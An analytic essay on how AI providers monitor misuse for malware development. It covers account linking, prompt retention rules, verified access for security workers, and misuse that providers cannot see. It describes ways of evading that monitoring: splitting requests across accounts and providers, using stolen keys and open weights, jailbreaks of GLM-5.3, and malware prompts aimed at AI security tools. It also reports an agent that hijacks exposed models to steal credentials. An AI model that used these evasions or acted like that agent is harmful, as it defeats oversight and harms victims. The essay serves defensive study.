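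Without a trusted authority, the only direct way to establish that two names belong to two computers is to set a task that one computer could not do alone. For example, the network could give every name a different puzzle that takes most of an ordinary computer's power to solve in time. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest computer that the network accepts can pass as ρ computers. The test can't demand more than the weakest computer has, and the attacker can supply that amount ρ times over.
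2. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of computers, because the same machine can take one test after another.
3. If the network accepts anyone for whom q existing members vouch, an attacker who controls q names can vouch for an unlimited number of new ones.
4. If c honest members each run their tests at different times, and q of them can admit a newcomer, even the weakest attacker can obtain about c/q names by satisfying a different group of q members each time.

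Douceur concludes that a large network without a central authority can't prevent the Sybil attack under realistic conditions. The proof doesn't apply directly to a model provider, which is a central authority that decides who gets an account and can keep a record of every applicant. Unlike computing power, a payment card has an identifying number, so a provider can notice when the same card pays for a second account.

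But a provider rarely knows its customers in person. It relies on email services, card companies and network operators to tell customers apart, and none of them promises that each person has only one address or card. Douceur warns that a system that depends on someone else's identifiers can lose its protection when those identifiers change for unrelated reasons.

Relying on others to vouch for users is a weak point for providers too. OpenAI's safety identifiers distinguish the end users of another company's app, but that company supplies them. They help when an honest company has a malicious user, but a malicious company can invent as many users as it likes.

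The cost of an account then matters a great deal. If an account costs c dollars and handles n requests before the provider bans it, an attacker who needs R requests has to spend about

c × R / n

on accounts. Suppose the provider bans each account after 50 requests. The 1,536 calls in the experiment by Hortea and colleagues would need 31 accounts. At an invented price of $1 each, that adds $31 to the cost of 200 programs. At $100 each, it adds $3,100, far more than the calls themselves cost. Detecting misuse in half as many requests has the same effect as doubling the price of an account, so a provider can work on either. The formula assumes that the provider can't connect the accounts. If it can, one ban removes all of them, and the attacker also loses the accounts still in reserve.

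*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that a defence based on monitoring requests is limited by how well the provider can link the identities behind them.

An attacker who uses a stolen key avoids the expense of opening an account, because the owner has already paid for it and passed the identity check. Making accounts harder to open may therefore increase demand for stolen keys.

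### Accounts compared with files

A provider can use account signals much as reputation systems used a file's connections. Google's CAMP could recognise a constantly changing fake antivirus program because it came from only a few IP addresses. Similarly, a provider can catch unique programs when the customers receiving them share a card or a server. But account fraudsters expect such checks, and Alibaba's first pool used disposable or disguised versions of nearly everything a provider would compare.

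Symantec's Polonium had almost no evidence for judging a file that existed on only one computer, and an account used for only one conversation poses the same problem. Unlike Polonium, a provider can address this by asking for payment or proof of identity before it provides anything.

Stolen access is a harder problem for a model provider than altered files are for a file reputation system. An attacker who changes a file gives it a new hash and loses the old file's good reputation, while a thief who uses a company's key benefits from the company's good reputation for as long as the key works.

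## What does monitoring cost legitimate users?

A provider doesn't know in advance which customers are attackers, so it has to look for misuse in everyone's requests. Honest customers can lose some privacy, because the provider may store their confidential text and its staff may read it. They can also lose working time when the provider blocks something harmless. Security workers are especially likely to be blocked this way, since many of their requests look like attacks.

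### What each method has to keep

A classifier can score a request with almost no history, and the provider can then delete the text. Account signals require records, but mostly of who the customer is and how the requests arrive. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud still records billing details and the number of tokens used when it stores no prompts for a customer using OpenAI's models.

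Patterns across requests are difficult to detect because a provider can compare a request only with earlier ones it has kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If the provider deletes each prompt after answering it, every variation looks like a first attempt.

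A provider can keep something smaller than the full text, such as the summaries Anthropic uses to monitor computer use. For one of its models, Google may turn customers' prompts into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are usually short, overlapping fragments of text that a computer can compare to find near-copies. They would probably work well for a prompt that malware repeats word for word, but badly for requests an attacker rephrases each time.

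### How long providers keep prompts and outputs

The table gives the rules for developers and business customers in late 2026, with two older entries. Google's rules for its Gemini developer service date from February 2026, and Microsoft last recorded a change to its rules in October 2025. Anthropic's retention periods come from its *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*, OpenAI's from its developer documentation, and Google's from its *Abuse monitoring*.

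| Service | What the company keeps | For how long | Who can get an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, most models | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Customers with a zero-retention agreement |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Eligible business customers, for now |
| OpenAI API | Logs that may include prompts and outputs | Usually up to 30 days | Customers whom OpenAI approves |
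| Gemini developer API | Prompts, added context and outputs | 55 days | None listed |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that a classifier finds suspicious | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Projects that the model's developer approves |
| Microsoft Azure | A sample, after signs of abuse | Not stated | Customers whom Microsoft approves |

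Microsoft's privacy page used to state a 30-day retention period. In February 2025, a user of its help forum noticed that the figure was gone, and a reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025) said that 30 days still applied.

Exemptions from prompt logging can depend more on the contract than on the risk. Google may log suspicious prompts from customers who accepted its online terms, but by default it doesn't log those from customers with a separate master agreement. Those customers are probably larger companies, which are easier to identify and hold responsible. A small firm with equally sensitive data gets less privacy.

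Zero data retention also has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years even under such an arrangement. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. Customers also lose features that require storage, such as Anthropic's batch processing.

### When staff can read the text

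Most of these rules let a company's staff read text only after software has flagged it. For its newest models, Anthropic lets a small set of approved reviewers see flagged conversations and records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Microsoft has AI models review suspicious samples first and adds human reviewers where necessary. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the human reviewers work there too.

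Limiting human review to flagged text protects most customers, but many of the customers whose text is reviewed have done nothing wrong. If attackers are as rare as in the earlier invented example, a provider that kept all flagged text for two years would mostly be keeping innocent people's text. Real systems often add a second automated check, which should reduce the share of flagged text that comes from innocent people, but the companies don't publish how much of the text their staff read is harmless.

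Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of both storage and human review. It may still run automated checks on each request as it arrives, and if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, it can restrict the customer or ask them to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers but gives no figures.

### The argument over zero retention

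On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero retention on its other models. The rule also applied on other companies' clouds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocked requests to the two models unless the customer had agreed to share data with Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* defends the rule by arguing that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, which is consistent with the laboratory tests of stateful monitors. But Anthropic asks only for "a meaningful period of time" and doesn't explain why that should be 30 days rather than a week or a year.

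Anthropic also reports that attackers have stolen business customers' login details, which it says is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. That is a good reason not to exempt a company just because it is trustworthy. However, the announcement doesn't describe any attacker using a zero-retention account, so it is evidence only that such accounts could hide misuse.

The company's misuse report from September is also inconclusive. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, the models with compulsory retention, and all the cyberattacks in the report used older or smaller models. This could mean the safeguards worked, but Fable and Mythos had been available for less than three months of the period the report covers.

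Customers can have legitimate reasons for wanting zero retention. A law firm may handle documents that its clients haven't allowed anyone else to store. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, and many told it that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. A company that lets another company store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change contracts. Microsoft accepts that some customers may not have the right to let it store and read their prompts. Storing prompts also creates a risk that someone will steal them.

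OpenAI largely accepted Anthropic's point about detection. The two companies disagreed mainly about who should hold the data, and OpenAI sided with customers on that. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, concedes that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI says it needs some context over time.

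### Monitoring data that the customer holds

OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, in which the customer keeps the prompts and outputs on its own systems and OpenAI's software looks for patterns in them. In another version, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted form and only the customer has the key. If the software finds a problem, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, but it can still act against the account.

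Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A customer can store the data in its own cloud account while Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of recent traffic. The software sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

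*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the announcement as a retreat after pressure from businesses. The headline slightly overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this permission, for example if someone misuses it.

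Both systems should work best against a stolen key, since the customer wants to stop the thief as much as the provider does. They offer less protection if the customer is the attacker, particularly if the warnings go to the people causing the harm. Restricting the arrangement to companies the provider has checked reduces this risk. Neither announcement gives a detection rate, so we don't know how much detection is lost compared with ordinary retention.

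### Access for people who defend computers

Keeping more history doesn't help a provider tell security workers from attackers if both keep sending the same kinds of request. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore ask security workers to identify themselves, and then relax some safeguards for those who do.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos is restricted to approved users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules for security workers as of October 6. Approved users get access to Mythos, with looser cyber safeguards on it and on recent Opus and Sonnet models.

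OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks. OpenAI added more levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws |
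| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests and vulnerability research |

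An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Companies that want Red Team Access must show much more. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with relevant certificates, and provide a recent client reference or redacted document. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

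Approval doesn't remove all restrictions. Anthropic still prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data at every level, and a security firm needs separate approval to use the programme for clients. OpenAI's approved customers must turn on the relaxed safeguards themselves. Daybreak Blue doesn't relax safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. That requires Daybreak Red, which individuals can't currently apply for.

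Verified accounts would be valuable to a thief, so Anthropic also checks how applicants protect them. Defense Access requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days and will ban long-lived keys from December 15, 2026. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, which a seven-day limit would have cut short unless they also stole the replacement key.

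Users who join a programme to get fewer blocks may have to accept more monitoring. In April, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with zero data retention couldn't join its programme. By July, Anthropic was suggesting that they set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. The October rules still require retention by default, except for organisations that Anthropic has exempted for Fable or Mythos. OpenAI treats retention and programme access separately, though a zero-retention project that uses its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model must have Private Safety Processing.

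These programmes favour people who already have credentials, much as CAMP favoured established software publishers. An independent researcher can get Anthropic's help with confirming a reported flaw, but can't apply for the level for developing exploits. A new testing firm may have to wait a year. The checks are still reasonable, because an attacker could easily claim to be an independent researcher, but they will exclude some honest people.

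### Complaints, appeals and missing figures

Not all researchers object to the blocks. In May 2026, the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. It called the block "the right call", since Anthropic knew nothing about the researcher before verifying them. The early approvals seemed to favour people with published work and a link to a particular organisation. A three-hour wait may not be typical. Anthropic's target is two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, which it says is taking longer because of high demand.

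A harsher post from the same month, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to banks' checks on their customers. The post argues that the system rejects people for behaving unusually, and questions whether Anthropic wants to prevent harm or to avoid legal liability. It gives no evidence about the motive, and Anthropic could want both. The comparison is fair in one respect, because security workers must prove they are honest before they can do work that is normal in their profession.

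Both companies acknowledge that approved users still run into blocks. Anthropic says it is refining its safeguards to reduce these mistakes. OpenAI asks users to send its support staff the exact message and a short description of the task, with sensitive details removed.

There seem to be no public figures on how often either company wrongly blocks security workers, how many applicants it rejects or how many appeals succeed. Anthropic has published refusal rates for its chemical and biological classifiers, but these cover a different subject and average over all customers, most of whom never ask for anything that resembles an attack. A classifier could refuse one request in 2,000 overall and still block a malware analyst several times a day.

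Providers also differ in how users can challenge a decision. Google includes an appeal link when it contacts a Gemini developer about a suspension or closed account. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its verification programme reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Under OpenAI's private system, staff can't see the text that caused an alert, and customers decide whether to share anything in support of an appeal. A customer who wants to show that the text was harmless may therefore have to give up some of the confidentiality the system was designed to protect.

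## What misuse can a provider not see?

Monitoring, retention and identity checks only affect people who use the provider's service. An attacker can run a model on a private computer, rent an open model from another company, or split the work among several providers. A provider then sees only some of the requests, or none, though someone else may still see part of the attack.

### Running a model privately

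An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer receives no prompts or outputs and has no account to close. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on control over access, which a developer permanently loses by releasing the weights. Training may still make the model refuse some requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it.

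The best-known example of malware built this way is PromptLock, which the antivirus maker ESET (2025) found on VirusTotal and announced as the first known AI-powered ransomware. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days later that the program was a research prototype from New York University rather than an attack.

PromptLock carried instructions in plain English, which an open-weight model turned into code while the program ran. For *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) ran the model on their own server and used other machines as the victims. They avoided hosted models partly because a provider would block such requests and might suspend the account. This suggests that providers' safeguards have an effect, but can also push people towards models that nobody monitors.

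The researchers tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on three types of computer. No two pieces of generated code were identical, even when the prompt was the same. The larger model often refused to read out private files and completed that step in only 10% to 40% of runs, but the ransomware continued without it. Repeated refusals on a hosted service would have given the provider a reason to look at the account, but these models weren't running on one, so no provider saw the refusals.

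An antivirus maker can still find the prompts in the file, and the victim's computer still has to carry out the attack. Raz and colleagues recorded one run in detail, found little of the heavy disk activity that usually reveals ransomware, and concluded that such attacks are harder to notice. But disk activity was low in that run because the model chose only nine files to encrypt, not because its code was new. Any program that changes so few files leaves a small trace.

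Recommended defences include planting decoy files that no legitimate program has a reason to open, and controlling which AI services a computer can contact. The network operator could see PromptLock's traffic rise and fall with its requests to the model, but the traffic went to a private server over an encrypted connection, so the operator might not realise that a model was answering. If the attacker generates the code before the attack, there may be no such connection. The antivirus maker and the victim can then examine only the finished program and its behaviour.

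### How capable are open-weight models?

In the experiment by Hortea and colleagues, models with up to 1.5 billion parameters rarely managed even a file search. The 20-billion-parameter model behind PromptLock wrote working code to list a user's files in every run. The comparison is rough, since PromptLock's task was somewhat simpler and the program could return errors to the model for correction. The 20-billion-parameter model did much worse at encryption. Only one of its eight programs that ran implemented the specified cipher correctly, while the 120-billion-parameter model always got it right.

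The smaller model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which a powerful home computer can handle. The larger one takes up 65 gigabytes, and the researchers ran it on a server with two professional graphics processors. Such a server is expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a criminal group.

Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. In July 2026 AISI reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, though neither finished. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be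 harder to attack.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a closed model from four months earlier. It then found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was better at developing exploits.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was even stronger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed publishing the weights by two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safeguards. Such a delay is one of the last steps a developer can take while it still controls access. The safeguards seem to have been too weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, and that the model could build complete exploits by itself.

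Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and accuses it of copying Claude. But the security research firm Irregular also rated GLM-5.3 highly. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

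These tests mostly measure how well a model breaks into systems, not how many different versions of a program it can write, but a model that can build an exploit unaided could almost certainly do the file search that the small models failed. As of late 2026, the limited ability of models that malware authors can run themselves is no longer a good reason to expect them to stay with hosted models.

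People disagree about how much harm this has caused. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run agents could transform cybercrime because they help with so many stages of an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes an earlier post in which Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. By October 30, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, Lambert still largely held that view but was nervous about it. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since a privately run model has no provider to report its misuse.

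### Open models on someone else's servers

An attacker who doesn't want to buy hardware can use a company that hosts open models, such as Hugging Face. The malware LameHug posed as an image generator while it sent requests through Hugging Face to the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which returned commands that collected documents and information about the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, says that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used it against Ukraine. It was the first malware that Google's analysts had seen query a language model in a live operation.

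A company that hosts a model for others can see the prompt, answer, credentials and network address behind each request, much as any other provider can. LameHug's prompts were fixed, according to a translated alert from Ukraine's computer emergency team in the AI Incident Database. A host that knew the wording could search for it, block it and revoke the credentials. LameHug sent its requests from infected computers, so a host's connection records could help identify the victims.

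Whether a host does any of this depends on what records it keeps and whether it has staff to investigate them. The prompts alone were also weak evidence of misuse, because an administrator might ask for the same commands to list a computer's hardware or copy documents. Google's analysts think the credentials were probably stolen, and if so, they identified the wrong person.

A host's ban also has less effect than a ban by the developer of a closed model. Google could cut PROMPTFLUX off from Gemini, but a user banned by one host can use the same open model through another host or download it. The model's developer can't prevent this and may never find out.

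The network operator can see useful signs of this misuse. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, written for companies that monitor their own networks, recommends looking for the group of Windows utilities that LameHug ran and for bulk copying of files into one folder. A connection to Hugging Face is another clue on a ministry's office computer, though it would mean little at a company that develops AI.

Sometimes the host doesn't know that attackers are using its model. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models whose owners have left them exposed, then uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owner could notice the extra load or read the server's logs, but someone who leaves a model open to strangers probably isn't watching it closely.

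### Work divided between companies

An attacker who uses several providers leaves each of them with less evidence. In the earlier invented example, about half of the accounts that reached 25 flags in 50 requests were malicious, and the rest belonged to security workers. If the attacker instead sends ten requests to each of five providers, and each provider investigates accounts with at least five flags in ten requests, only about 19% of the investigated accounts are malicious. Each provider also has a 17% chance of missing the attacker, and one that catches the attacker stops only a fifth of the work.

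Dividing the work among providers by task could make misuse harder to detect, because one provider might receive only requests that look harmless. Its classifier would then flag a smaller share of requests, and the provider might have no reason to investigate.

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who stole several providers' API keys from one AI company and then used them to attack that company and others. Each provider could see only the requests that reached its own models. The company that owned the keys was better placed to notice the misuse, because the extra use would count against its accounts with every provider. The French-speaking attacker who relied on stolen keys also compared findings from different models, so Claude's answers were only part of that work.

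Some work never reaches a provider. A Russian operator used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic concluded from the reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning had happened offline. Anthropic also says it loses sight of influence operations once they go live, and relies on public reporting and data from other platforms to learn what happened next. Similarly, a provider loses sight of malware once the customer copies the code and leaves.

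### What companies tell each other

Each company sees a different part of an attack, so sharing can recover evidence that none of them has alone. In the radio case, the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner had studied who created and funded the station, and its tip prompted the Anthropic review that ended with the operator's removal. Anthropic then built automated checks for similar behaviour. OpenAI also disrupted an influence operation after a lead from Meta. Both cases involved propaganda, however, and the outsider could start from published material, which outsiders don't have when a malware author's code is still unfinished.

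The case of the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 shows how two companies can see different parts of a malware operation. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers were stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's September report described the group that used this method and how its agents built and maintained the tools. The two reports complement each other, but Anthropic doesn't credit Microsoft's report with exposing the group's accounts, so the case is not evidence that sharing information led to the disruption.

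Companies mostly share indicators, details that help others recognise the same attacker. Anthropic publishes network addresses, domain names and the names of malware families. A security firm can add these to its products, and another provider can check them against its own accounts. But attackers can read the same lists and replace whatever is on them. GTG-20006 already used disposable servers. A file's hash would be one of the least useful indicators against a group that kept rebuilding its malware.

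LameHug shows that publishing details of malware can help defenders but doesn't stop its developers from changing it. The Ukrainian alert described the malware in enough detail for others to work with, and Splunk's guidance gives network operators ways to detect it. But Google Threat Intelligence Group also found newer samples with added disguises and a different way of communicating with the attackers.

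After the ShinyHunters intrusions, Anthropic contacted authorities, other companies and victims to help them deal with the damage. Anthropic describes this outreach only in general terms, so we can't tell how many attacks it stopped.

### How much misuse is out of sight?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 tracker lists five malware families with AI features. Four are designed to use a model, and the fifth, FRUITSHELL, contains prompts aimed at AI-based security tools.

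| Malware | Where the model's answers came from | Who could see the requests | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Google | Experimental |
| LameHug | An open model reached through Hugging Face | The host | Used in operations |
| PromptLock | An open model on a private server | The researchers who ran it | Research prototype |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Probably the tools' provider, if the model was hosted | Used in operations |

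Of the four programs here, only the university's ran its model privately, but four is far too few to estimate how often attackers do this. The sample also favours hosted models, because analysts can search files for API keys. Malware written with a private model may contain no trace of that model. Providers' reports favour hosted models even more, because they cover only the providers' own services.

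There is better evidence that attackers still wanted hosted models in the first half of 2026. They stole keys, bought access from resellers and came back after bans, which would make little sense if a free download worked as well. GTG-50020 tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways. But Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, around the time Zhipu was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, so they can't show whether attackers have switched to downloadable models since.

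If providers reported less misuse, the drop would be hard to interpret. It could mean that safeguards had discouraged attackers, or that attackers had moved to models no provider can monitor.
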